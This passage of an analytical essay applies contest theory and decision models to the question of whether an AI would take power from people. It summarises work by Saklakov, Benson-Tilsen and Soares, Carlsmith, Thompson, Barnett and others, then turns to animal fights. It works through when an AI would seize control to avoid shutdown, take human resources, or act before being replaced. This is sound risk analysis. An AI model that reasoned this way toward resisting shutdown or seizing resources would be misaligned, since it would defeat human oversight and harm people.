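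The value of cooperation also depends on how long people will let the AI keep running. Saklakov (2026) models the risk of shutdown in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI earns 1 unit of reward in every period in which it runs. While people remain in control, they shut it down with probability p in each period. The AI can instead take control permanently, but it then loses C once, along with that period's reward. It values a reward one period away at γ times a reward now, so a patient AI has a γ close to 1.

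Cooperating for as long as people allow is then worth

1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

and taking control at once is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The AI does better by taking control if C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth 50.25, and secure control is worth 99 before subtracting what the AI loses in the takeover, so C* is 48.75. The AI would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to remove a 1 percent risk of shutdown in each period. If a takeover would lose it 60, it cooperates. If it later becomes capable enough to take over while losing only 40, it takes over, even though its goals and patience haven't changed.

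Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which leaves out the uncertainty that mattered most to Shulman. If the AI instead succeeds with probability q, and people shut it down for good when it fails, an attempt is worth 99q − C. At C = 20, the AI would attempt a takeover only if q were above 0.71, so a 90 percent chance of success would be enough but an even chance would not.

Shutdown is the AI's only reason to fight in this model. At p = 0 the formula gives C* = −1, so the AI would not take control even at C = 0, because it would lose one period's reward and gain nothing. At γ = 0.99, the motive disappears once p falls below about one in ten thousand. People could therefore prevent a fight by convincing the AI that they would never switch it off, but they would then have given up the control they were afraid of losing, much as they would with Zador's force field around the off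 switch.

People may also act first. Saklakov argues that if both sides know the AI would lose nothing by fighting, trust between them cannot last, because people will try to shut the AI down before it attacks. This would make the AI more willing to fight. If it is certain that it will be shut down after the current period, p is 1 and C* rises from 48.75 to 98.

### Taking without a fight

Saklakov's model includes an opponent for the AI to confront. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use a model without an opponent to examine when an agent would leave a place alone.

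Their universe consists of separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent divides its resources, which include technology as well as matter and energy, among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, preserve them or produce more. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows whichever plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

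The main concept is a "cheap lunch". This is a course of action in one region that may tie up some resources for a while but loses none of them, and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are their example, since making them takes energy that they later pay back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the following:

- Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and one of its best plans leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one best plan draws resources from that region.
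- Suppose the new resources would also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Then every best plan draws resources from the region.
- Suppose the agent does care about the region, but the gap between the region's best and worst states matters less to it than the extra it could achieve elsewhere. Then every best plan still draws resources from the region.

For example, suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without a region's resources and 130 with them. If events in the region can change its utility by at most 20, it takes the resources. If events there can change its utility by as much as 40, the theorem doesn't determine whether it takes them.

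A toy example called the Bit Universe shows that an agent may care about a region and still ruin it. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives the region where people live no weight, and other regions contain enough 0s worth flipping, it burns every bit in the human region or all but one. If it gives the human region some weight, it burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, people who valued the original pattern lose it.

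This model has no fights, because people appear in it only as part of a region's state. They can lose everything they have without a contest. Their power to resist matters indirectly, through the definition of a cheap lunch, and plays the same part as injury does in contest theory. If they can permanently destroy some of what the agent sends into their region, the agent's plan is no longer a cheap lunch and the theorems don't cover it, although a raid that gains more than it loses may still be worthwhile.

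Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an AI would trade with people for as long as trade gained it more than force did, but they think it is reasonable to expect trade only while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also argue that the far greater energy available in space would not lead a powerful AI to ignore Earth, because it could take both. It would leave Earth's resources alone only if taking them used more resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible, since an average square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million more in biomass.

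The proofs describe an idealised agent that maximises a fixed utility function perfectly, which no real system could do. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction or shutdown only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model does not show when a more limited agent would start to behave like this. They say that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious, and that they aimed to state its assumptions exactly.

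### How easy takeover would have to be

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) sets out what has to be true of an AI before it would rationally try to take power. It has to make plans, act on them, stick to them long enough, and consider plans that involve taking power. It also has to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, however useful they would be. Finally, taking power has to be its best option overall.

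Contest theory does not depend on whether animals plan, because natural selection can produce behaviour that looks calculated in an animal that calculates nothing. An AI would need another source for such behaviour. Carlsmith thinks developers are already working on planning ability, since they want systems that can carry out a scientific experiment or run a company on their own. He is less sure that an AI's incentives will favour taking power, and he thinks writers on AI risk, himself included, have often been vague about those incentives.

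To analyse the incentives, he compares the AI's best plan for seizing power with its best plan that does not involve seizing power. The result depends on the chance of success and on four attitudes:

- satisfaction, or how much the AI likes the peaceful plan;
- ambition, or how much it wants what success would bring;
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way; and
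- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under a false identity.

Some invented numbers show how the attitudes interact. Suppose keeping her job is worth 0 to her, life on the run with the money 50, the lying and stealing −20, and getting caught −100. At even odds the theft is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 100 = −35, so she stays honest. With a 95 percent chance of success it is worth 23.5, so she steals. But if the lying and stealing counted for −60, she would stay honest even if success were certain. As her chances improve, her fear of failure matters less but her inhibition matters just as much.

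Carlsmith argues that in the classic case for AI takeover, inhibitions don't stop the AI because the case assumes it has overwhelming power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. An AI that could take over easily and by many routes would not have to worry about failing, and it could probably find a route that avoided whatever it objected to doing. If it objected to deceiving people, for instance, it could look for a plan without deception. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

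If takeover is difficult, or possible by only a few routes, we can no longer conclude that an AI would try to seize power just because power would be useful to it. Whether it would try depends on its particular options and motives. In the contest models, the decision to fight also depends on the chance of winning, but a contestant usually has only one way to fight. In Carlsmith's analysis, the number of ways matters too, because an AI with few of them is more likely to be held back by its own inhibitions.

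Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. He does not think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AIs would already exist, some working on security against their successor, and rival projects would also be advancing quickly. He recommends working on both an AI's options and its motives, without expecting either to be perfect, much as societies make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong.

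### What the argument takes for granted

Contest theory supplies the part of the argument about cost. Its models assume, rather than show, that an AI would want something people have (the resource has a positive value), would give their welfare little weight (each contestant counts only its own payoff), and would not be stopped by anyone else (there are only two contestants).

The usual argument that an AI would want what people have is instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI need not want to get rid of people. It might have a vast number of strange goals, and happy, free people would not be the best way to fulfil any of them. More resources, and fewer rivals to share them with, would help it pursue any goal that it could never fully satisfy. This reasoning does not apply to an AI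 whose goals are all easy to satisfy, which is why Shulman's first suggestion addresses the cause of the problem. How many possible goals lead to power-seeking is still disputed.

The assumption about welfare matters most, because changing it changes the result at every level of strength. Suppose the stronger side gives a loss to the weaker side w times the weight it gives an equal loss of its own. If the weaker side yields, taking a resource worth V to the taker and L to the loser has a net value of V − wL. This value does not depend on the chance of winning a fight, so an agent with w above V/L leaves the resource alone however strong it becomes. If people stood to lose a thousand times as much as the AI stood to gain, a weight of just over one thousandth would protect them.

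Saklakov treats an aligned AI, one that shares human aims, similarly. He assumes that the AI's penalty for confronting people is larger than any possible gain, and proves that it never confronts them. The result follows directly from the assumption, so it does not show that anyone could build such an AI. But because the penalty comes from the AI's own values, it does not shrink as people become relatively weaker, as deterrence does.

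A small amount of concern may still not be enough. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, if the agent's concern for a region is bounded, a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs it. Their Bit Universe agent also cared about the wrong feature of the region. The weight w protects people only if the AI measures their losses roughly as they would. And people would have trouble finding out what w is while an AI is weak, because an AI with no concern for them has good reason to behave as well as one that cares.

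The models also leave out anyone who might intervene. An AI that vastly outmatches humanity might not outmatch humanity together with other AIs, so those systems could restore some of the deterrence that people can no longer provide alone. Carlsmith expects other AIs to be important for this reason, but they might join forces against people, or each might separately stop taking instructions. He uses the term "global vulnerability" for conditions in which people keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it or because people succeed in restricting what AIs can do. He thinks the default path to superintelligent agents leads to some form of it. Systems that do not pursue long-term goals, such as a program that checks code for hidden backdoors, could do some of the guarding, since they would have little use for lasting power.

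## The case that a far stronger party would still hold back

A far stronger AI might spare people if it wanted what they produce. Similarly, a dairy farmer keeps most of his herd alive because he wants milk next year, even though the cows couldn't stop him from slaughtering them all. The AI might also spare people if leaving them alone took fewer resources than removing them, or if it had to follow rules it shared with other AIs. These reasons could still hold when people can no longer deter an attack.

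### A misaligned AI that wants zinc

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes the case about production in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). The paper describes an imagined AI that gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which takes zinc, and people own the zinc. Thompson weakens people's position step by step and asks each time whether the AI would take everything.

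He begins with the case where people can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people can either accept the loss or spend resources to recover the zinc and impose a sanction, such as a fine, a cap on the AI's electricity or the loss of its internet access. The numbers below are invented to fit his assumptions.

| Outcome | AI's payoff | People's payoff |
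|---|---|---|
| AI trades | 4 | 5 |
| AI steals, people do nothing | 10 | −8 |
| AI steals, people punish it | −5 | −3 |

Thompson solves the game by backward induction, working out the last move first. If the AI steals the zinc, people get −3 by punishing it and −8 by accepting the theft, so they punish it. The AI foresees this and trades, because trading gives it 4 and stealing would give it −5. If punishing the AI left people with −9 instead, they would accept the theft, and the AI would foresee that and steal. The threat works only if people would still want to carry it out after the theft.

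An AI with no respect for the law would still obey it here if it chose the cheapest way to get zinc, and Thompson suggests that economising might itself be a convergent instrumental goal. He accepts that people would let some AI crime go unpunished, as societies do with human crime, when enforcement would cost more than the harm. An AI could exploit this by keeping the value of each theft just below the cost of punishing it, unless people punished early thefts at a loss to deter later ones.

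This first case still depends on people's power to punish, so it offers no protection from an AI that can evade all punishment. Thompson removes that power in the next cases.

### Rulers with and without rivals

Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory. Each can take anything from the people in its own territory but can't rob the other AIs. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The game repeats forever, and in each period the local AI can trade, steal everything, or skim (take some zinc but leave enough that people stay). If it ever steals everything, people start moving away and never come back.

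Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything once, T what it gets in each period by skimming, and R what it can still take in each later period after people have left. Let δ be the weight the AI gives to a payoff one period away. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δR/(1 − δ), so the AI skims if

δ(S − R) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is what the AI would lose in the next period because people had left, discounted to today. The right-hand side is the extra zinc it would get today by taking everything. With S = 10, T = 6 and R = 2, the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. It never trades, because Thompson assumes that any form of theft gains the AI more than buying. He calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

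This protects people only if some rival would treat them better. Thompson assumes one would, perhaps because it wanted less zinc or was more benevolent. If every AI wanted zinc equally badly, people would gain little by moving, and the local AI would have less reason to fear losing them. The protection could also fail if the AIs agreed not to compete, or if one became much stronger than the rest.

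In Thompson's next case, people cannot leave, and a single AI controls everything they will ever produce. The AI therefore has a stake in their future output, as a ruler does in what subjects produce. Thompson takes this idea, called an encompassing interest, from the economist Mancur Olson. If the AI takes everything now, people have little reason to make much zinc later. If it takes a moderate tax in every period, they keep producing. The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that R is now small because people who expect to lose everything produce little.

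With the same numbers and δ = 0.95, taxing people forever is worth 120 to the AI and stealing everything 48. At δ = 0.4, taxing is worth 10 and stealing about 11.3, so the AI steals. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

But an AI that never ages may still expect to be replaced, and that risk lowers the weight it gives to later payoffs, as in Saklakov's shutdown model. If δ is 0.95 but the AI has an even chance of losing power in each period, it gives the next period's payoffs a weight of only 0.475, and with these payoffs it steals everything. A ruler therefore has more reason to hold back when its power is secure.

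Even a secure ruler might take a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people would produce 100 if the AI left them alone, and that a tax at rate t would cut their output to 100(1 − t). The AI's revenue would be 100t(1 − t), which is highest when t is one half. At that rate people would produce 50 and keep 25, compared with the 100 they would have had if left alone. If they would go on working however little they kept, the tax that raised the most would leave them only enough to stay productive.

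Thompson points out that the AI might limit itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, if the promise led people to produce enough extra. He also applies his reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education whenever this increased what it could extract from them over time. He concludes that its self-interest would be "a shield against gratuitous cruelty". That is a reason to expect people to survive, but they would have no claim to freedom or to most of what they make.

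### Payment in advance

In the last case the AI has no long-term stake, because it gets only one chance to take anything. This might happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same zinc. For this case, Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

People now move first. If they produced a large surplus, the AI would steal it, so they make only what they need to live on and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI can steal what they have, ignore them and do something else, or pay and wait. Suppose a completed trade is worth 10 to the AI, ignoring people is worth 6, and stealing is worth 2. Stealing is then its worst option. It pays if the trade, discounted for the wait, is still worth at least 6, or 60 percent of its full value. Otherwise it leaves people alone.

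People deliver what they promised because the AI would seize what they had left if they didn't. The AI's strength therefore makes their promise believable, so the two sides can trade even though only the AI could enforce a contract.

The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, but it might be able to force people to produce it. Thompson's model leaves out that option and lets the AI only steal, trade or walk away, although his own remarks about slavery assume that people do work under compulsion. If the AI can force people to work, they lose most of the bargaining power that withholding their labour gives them in this last case.

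Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted. He also writes that "humanity's welfare progressively worsens" from one case to the next, but this is his judgement and does not follow from his payoffs. He does not put the cases on a common scale. He gives people the same loss under a patient AI whether or not they can leave, and in the last case a patient AI pays them, which is their best outcome in that game.

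### When the land would yield more without people

In the cases with a ruler, the AI is assumed to get less in the long run if people stop producing (R < T in the model). This assumption fails if the AI has a better use for the land and energy that people use.

Suppose people pay the AI a tribute of 50 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that is worth 50/0.05, or 1,000, today. If machines on the same land, using the same energy, would yield 80 a year without any people, that stream is worth 1,600, and the AI gains by replacing people if doing so costs less than 600. R would then be larger than T in Thompson's condition, and stealing would beat taxing at every value of δ.

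Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here it can endanger them, because a more patient AI gives more weight to a permanent increase in its income. Suppose replacing people would cost the AI a one-time 1,000. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra 30 a year is worth 600, so the AI keeps collecting tribute. At 1 percent, it is worth 3,000, so the AI replaces them.

Delay protects people less if the AI can collect tribute while it prepares. If it had to clear the land first and then spend ten years building the machines with no income, the 1,600 would be worth about 982 today, slightly less than the tribute. But if it could prepare the machines elsewhere and collect tribute until they were ready, the combined income would be worth about 1,368.

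These figures show only that an encompassing interest protects people while they are the AI's best source of income, not that people would stop being its best source. Thompson gives comparative advantage as a reason people might remain useful even to an AI that was better than they were at making zinc.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

According to the theory of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything can still gain by trading with one that is worse at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one thing they give up to make another.

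Suppose an AI can use an hour to make either 100 kilograms of zinc or 100 engineering designs, while a person can make either 1 kilogram of zinc or a hundredth of a design. To make a kilogram of zinc, the AI gives up one design, while the person gives up only a hundredth of a design. If they trade half a design for each kilogram, both gain. The person gets fifty times as many designs as they could have made in the same time. The AI gives up half as many designs as it would by making the zinc itself, even though it is a hundred times better than the person at making zinc.

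This result compares trade with no trade, and assumes that each side starts with its own land, tools and time and keeps them unless it agrees to sell. So it cannot show that an AI would rather buy zinc from the owners of a mine than take the mine. If the AI could seize the mine using few resources and run it with machines, it might do better than under any trade the owners would accept.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. The AI will trade at most one design for a kilogram of zinc, since it can make the kilogram itself by giving up one design. A person who makes 8 kilograms in an eight-hour day can therefore earn at most 8 designs. Suppose the land and energy needed to feed that person for a day could instead run machines that produced 20 designs. The landowner would earn more by running the machines than by selling the person food. The person would gain from every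 sale of zinc but still wouldn't earn enough to live on.

The ceiling on wages can also fall. If the AI learned to make zinc ten times as fast while its design work stayed the same, the most it would trade for a day's zinc would drop from 8 designs to 0.8. The person would still have a comparative advantage in zinc.

People who owned enough farmland could escape this problem by growing their own food, or could become rich by renting the land out. But their safety would then depend on owning land, which the AI might take.

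### Leaving people alone

An AI with no use for human labour might also have no reason to bother people. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay for Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues that a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

Brennan-Marquez supports his prediction with examples of relations between species. People could probably wipe out bees, but they want the pollination. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, and swimmers usually move away. People hardly think about plankton at all. He thinks relations like these are far more common than one species eradicating or subjugating another, and he sees no reason to expect a different pattern between AI and people.

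Brennan-Marquez argues that greater capability makes avoidance easier as well as elimination. He is answering the objection that an AI could eliminate people far more easily than people could eliminate jellyfish. Suppose people invented a device that killed whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy. If divers could also use it to kill only the jellyfish in front of them, they would have little reason to exterminate the rest. He concludes that the decision depends on which option is easier, and that greater capability is at least as likely to favour avoidance. Zador similarly remarks that an omnipotent robot would have endless alternatives to killing people.

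The argument for holding back works for an opponent that is only a nuisance. Suppose eliminating it would take 100 units of resources and avoiding it would take 40. If the stronger side becomes ten times as capable and both amounts fall to a tenth, elimination takes 10 units and avoidance takes 4, so avoidance is still the better choice.

But the comparison changes when the opponent also holds something worth taking. Suppose elimination costs 100 and frees resources worth 20, while avoidance costs 40. Elimination then has a net cost of 80, twice the cost of avoidance. If greater capability cuts both costs to a tenth, elimination yields a net gain of 10 while avoidance still costs 4, so the stronger side does better by eliminating its opponent. In this example, the switch comes once both costs fall below a third of their original level. The falling cost of avoidance can't prevent the switch,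 because the value of the resources doesn't fall along with the costs.

Brennan-Marquez also discusses conflict over resources, suggesting that an AI in need of energy might find a better way to collect it, or might share existing supplies with people to keep the peace. But a new source of energy would not make the old one worthless, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued about energy in space. And keeping the peace benefits the AI only if people can cause it trouble. Brennan-Marquez argues partly on that basis, pointing out that small groups have often done serious damage to much larger ones.

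Brennan-Marquez's count of species also includes many that are not in a contest with people. People ignore plankton mostly because they have no other use for the water where plankton live. Species in the way of farming or logging are a closer comparison, and he grants that human indifference has left many rainforest species considerably worse off. He also grants that an AI with the goal of turning the Earth into a perfect sphere might doom civilisation, whereas one whose only goal was to master Go might hardly affect it. How people would fare under an indifferent AI therefore depends on how many resources its goals would use up.

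He is more hopeful about cooperation. He argues that people don't employ ants because they can't explain the work to them, even though ants could get into spaces too small or dangerous for anyone else. An AI could talk to people. If it wanted to collect rare orchids, it might pay people to look for them instead of building robots. Even if it built the robots, it might still need people to train them. The training would presumably end once the robots had learned enough, and the replacement calculation would then apply.

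Some forms of cooperation would amount to domestication, which Brennan-Marquez doesn't think is necessarily catastrophic. He mentions Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend their energy finding food. His domesticated people and Thompson's taxed subjects might live much the same way. Both writers count such a life as a success because they compare it with extinction.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if it did more harm. But an AI that needs nothing people produce has little reason to accept the payment. People could perhaps offer land or energy, but a far stronger AI might take those without agreeing to stop.

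### Whether strength lowers the value of the prize

The case for indifference would be stronger if powerful contestants generally wanted less of what weak ones have. *Kleptoparasitic Interactions under Asymmetric Resource Valuation* (Broom, Rychtář and Sykes, 2014) allows for this in a model of animals that steal food from each other, where an animal's fighting ability can affect both how much it values the food and how likely it is to win.

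One animal owns the food, and a thief arrives. The thief decides whether to try to steal it, and the owner then decides whether to fight. A fight costs each side c, whoever wins. Each animal's chance of winning is its share of their combined fighting ability, so an animal with ability 3 beats one with ability 1 three times in four. The food is worth fr^b to an animal with ability r, where f sets the general value of the food and b sets the effect of strength:

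- If b is zero, strong and weak animals value the food equally.
- If b is positive, strong animals value it more. This might be true of a territory that its owner has to defend for a long time.
- If b is negative, strong animals value it less. The western buffalo bream, a fish that tends a garden of algae, is a possible example, because stronger fish probably have larger gardens and so less need of any one meal.

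Broom and colleagues found that fights occur mainly between weak animals when b is negative and mainly between strong ones when it is positive. When b is below −1, a strong thief may leave a weak owner alone, because the thief would lose more in a fight than the food is worth to it, while the owner needs the food enough to defend it. A strong owner may even surrender food to a weak thief that it would almost certainly beat, again because the stronger animal wants the food less.

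But this restraint can disappear when the mismatch is extreme. If b = −2, f = 10 and c = 2, and the food is worth 10 to an owner with fighting ability 1, the formulas give the following results for thieves of different strength.

| Thief's fighting ability | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.8 | Thief attacks and owner fights |
| From about 1.8 to 4 | Thief leaves owner alone |
| Above 4 | Thief takes the food and owner does not fight |

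A thief with ability 3 values the food at only about 1.1, so it won't fight for it. A thief with ability 5 values the food even less, at 0.4, but takes it anyway. The owner would win only one fight in six against this thief, so defending the food isn't worthwhile, and the thief can take it without a fight. The food's low value deters the weaker thief only because that thief would have to fight for it.

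An owner in greater need would defend its food against stronger thieves, so thieves can hold back over a wide range of strength, but a strong enough thief would still take any particular owner's food. This would change if taking undefended food also meant giving something up, such as time the thief could spend better elsewhere. A thief with ability 5 would then leave the food alone if what it gave up was worth more than 0.4. An AI might ignore people's possessions for the same reason, but only while the effort of taking them outweighed their value to it.

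The model doesn't determine whether b would be positive or negative for an AI. An AI with a limited goal might want less as it acquired more, as a well-fed animal does. That would support Brennan-Marquez, and it would also describe the easily satisfied systems that Shulman recommended building. But an AI that could always use more energy or hardware could do more with each extra unit as it became more capable, so it might place more value on the resources people hold.

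### Law and trade among many AIs

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, argues that AIs will mostly get what they want by trading and compromising within a system of laws. He doubts that any single AI, or any united group of them, will be able to take over the world. Wealth, national power and company revenue are unequally distributed, but one party rarely holds more than 80 percent of the total. AIs will also differ because developers train and adjust them differently, and even identical copies might each care about their own fate. Barnett expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, which would give people time to notice a growing coalition and respond.

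He adds that an AI able to win a war would probably still do better by working within the system, getting rich and buying what it wanted. War is wasteful and can go wrong. An easily beaten opponent is also no great threat, so defeating it brings little benefit. He expects the laws that govern AIs to develop from existing ones, so he thinks people could keep substantial legal rights, and perhaps a lot of wealth from property and investments, even after becoming relatively powerless. He puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10 percent, and thinks it might be considerably higher in the very long run.

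A simple bargaining example supports his point about war but also shows how little humanity might keep. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100, and each would lose 5 by fighting a war. If the AI would win with probability 0.99, it expects 99 − 5 = 94 from war, and humanity expects 1 − 5 = −4. Both sides would do better with a settlement that gives the AI more than 94, so a war would be irrational. But that settlement would leave humanity with less than 6. If the AI's chance of winning were only 0.6, humanity could keep almost 45.

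So Barnett's argument needs laws that keep people's property from being up for negotiation. One reply is that parties with military power have often used it to seize or tax the property of those without it. AIs of similar strength have good reason to respect each other's property, since each could retaliate. The same rules would protect people only if other AIs penalized any AI that robbed a person. They might do so because they traded with the victims or feared being robbed next. But if AIs could easily tell human property from their own, they could divide up the human property and still respect each other's.

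Critics also cite colonial history, in which Spain could conquer territory in the Americas without uniting with England, and the two could remain rivals throughout. Barnett answers that colonial wars took place between societies with separate legal systems and little shared history, whereas AIs would develop inside human institutions. He also doubts that Europeans profited much from colonising Africa, compared with what they gain from trade today. His argument about institutions would matter most if AIs depended on those institutions for their own security and could not easily exclude people from them.

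An AI's losses from a war might also be small compared with what it could win. Suppose an AI hoped to build on the scale of the solar system, and a war on Earth would delay it by fifty years. The delay would reduce the project's value by about 91 percent at an annual discount rate of 5 percent, but by only about 5 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. The damage would therefore give a very patient AI little reason to avoid the war. Even people who could not fight the AI might threaten its plans by building another AI with different goals.

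An AI might also have to act quickly if it expected its advantage to be temporary, either because people were learning to build better-aligned systems or because its developer planned to replace it with a successor that did not share its goals. Getting rich slowly within the law would then be of little use to it. It might prefer to negotiate a transfer of power, but the two sides would have trouble arranging a large and reliable transfer within a few years. Barnett considered this objection stronger than the others he had met. His remedy is to give AIs legal rights, so that they have something to lose from a revolt and a peaceful way to pursue their interests.

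The remedy would work only if those rights lasted. If AIs with property rights but no say in government came to hold nearly all the world's capital within a few years, governments elected by people might tax most of it away. AIs that expected this would have a reason to seize power first. Giving them political power in proportion to their numbers or wealth would remove that reason, but the safety of people's property would then depend on the AIs' goodwill or self-interest.

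## When the weaker side fights anyway

In the calculations so far, a weaker animal that retreats gets a payoff of 0, meaning it carries on as if the contest had never happened. Some animals can't do that. If an animal needs a territory to breed and owners hold every one, retreating means having no offspring, and an injury can hardly make things worse.

### Nothing to lose

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, used this situation to criticise the idea that animals settle important disputes by ownership or size. Maynard Smith and Parker had treated V and D as fixed numbers. Grafen pointed out that both depend on how the rest of the population behaves. Where everyone respects ownership, a winner keeps its territory for a long time, so V is high. A non-owner that always retreats will breed only if it finds an empty territory, so it loses little if injured, and D is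 low. If no territory ever falls vacant, D is zero. An intruder then gains by attacking, and respect for owners breaks down.

Grafen called this the desperado effect. It requires that territories last for some time, that animals need one to reproduce, and that vacant ones are rare. Speckled wood butterflies meet none of these conditions. They hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor that may be gone two hours later, so a butterfly without a patch can soon find one.

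Size can also create desperados if the winners of fights do all the breeding, because a small adult stays small and will never breed if it always gives way. Age does not create them when older animals win, because a young animal that gives way can expect its own turn later and would risk losing that turn by fighting. The reverse rule, in which the young win, would be unstable because the old would never get another turn.

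In the running example, V = 10 and D = 20. Suppose that yielding is as bad for the weaker side as injury, so it is worth −20 instead of 0. At x = 0.99, a fight is worth −19.7 to the weaker side, so it fights. The fight is worth 9.7 to the stronger side, compared with 10 if the weaker side had yielded. Resistance therefore does not deter the stronger side, which still gains by attacking.

The table shows how much yielding must cost the weaker side before it prefers to fight.

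| x | Weaker side fights if yielding costs it more than | Value of the fight to the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | +7 |
| 0.99 | 19.7 | +9.7 |

At x = 0.6, the weaker side will fight if it is moderately desperate, and the prospect of that fight deters the stronger side from attacking. The weaker side fights at x = 0.99 only if yielding is almost exactly as bad as injury, and the stronger side attacks anyway.

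Grafen expected a non-owner with no other prospects to fight even with a small chance of winning, and he thought small departures from his three conditions would make little difference. In an extreme mismatch, however, they can change whether the animal fights. Suppose a territory is worth ten offspring, the loser of a fight dies, and an animal that retreats has a 2 percent chance of finding a vacant territory. Retreating is worth 0.2 offspring. With a 10 percent chance of winning (x = 0.9), fighting is worth 1 offspring, so the animal fights. With a 1 percent chance (x = 0.99), fighting is worth only 0.1, so it keeps looking.

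Desperation also affects owners. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) note that an owner that gives up its territory becomes a non-owner with the same poor prospects as the intruder, so it has as much reason to fight. In their model, constant fighting is stable when non-owners die young, owners live long and non-owners rarely come across a territory.

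Fighting also improves those prospects for the survivors, because it kills some of their competitors. Suppose, in the model, that owners die of other causes at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time and non-owners at a rate of 0.3, that each non-owner visits two occupied territories per unit of time, and that the loser of a fight dies one time in five. If non-owners never challenge owners, there are three non-owners per territory. If they always do, there are about 1.3, so an animal that waits has fewer rivals for each vacancy.

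There is little field evidence for the effect. A chapter on aggressive small males in Lesley Morrell's University of Glasgow thesis cites red-winged blackbirds and *Anolis* lizards, in which forced takeovers of territories are rare and seem to be harder on an animal than waiting for a vacancy. It also cites an experiment on a cichlid fish in which fights were shorter and none escalated when losers could leave the arena. Desperation may therefore be common in laboratory tanks because the animals have nowhere to go. Grafen suggested that observers in the field might miss it because a non-owner may visit many territories, looking for vacancies and weak owners, before its one serious fight. An observer would then record many peaceful retreats.

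### Fighting to the death

An animal's future is also what it stakes in a fatal fight. Let F be what it can expect from the rest of its life if it leaves. If it fights to the death and wins with probability q, it gets V + F, and if it loses it gets nothing. Fighting is the better choice when q(V + F) is greater than F, or when

V/F > (1 − q)/q.

An animal should fight an equal opponent to the death only if the prize is worth more to it than the rest of its life. If it has only a one in a hundred chance of winning, the prize has to be worth more than 99 times as much as the rest of its life. So a vastly outmatched animal fights to the death only if it has almost no future without the prize.

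Enquist and Leimar's *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) adds learning to this comparison by extending their sequential assessment game so that a fight can end in death as well as retreat. It finds that the balance between the value of the resource and the value of the future is an important influence on fatal fighting. Comparisons between species are consistent with this. According to *Fatal fighting in fig wasps*, regular fatal fights generally occur over a limited resource that has a major effect on an animal's lifetime reproduction. *Phylogeography of lethal male fighting in a social spider mite* lists other possible causes, including how closely males are related and how rarely they meet competitors, since killing a rival is more useful to a male that will meet few others.

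The stronger animal also risks its future. If V = 10 and the stronger animal's future is worth 1,000, a fight to the death at x = 0.99 is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 to it, so it should leave a determined opponent alone. A contestant with a very long future might therefore be easier to deter than one that expects to die soon. But the threat still depends on the weaker side having a real chance of killing it. At x = 0.999, the stronger animal's future would have to be worth more than 9,990 to deter it from fighting.

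### Small males and plentiful resources

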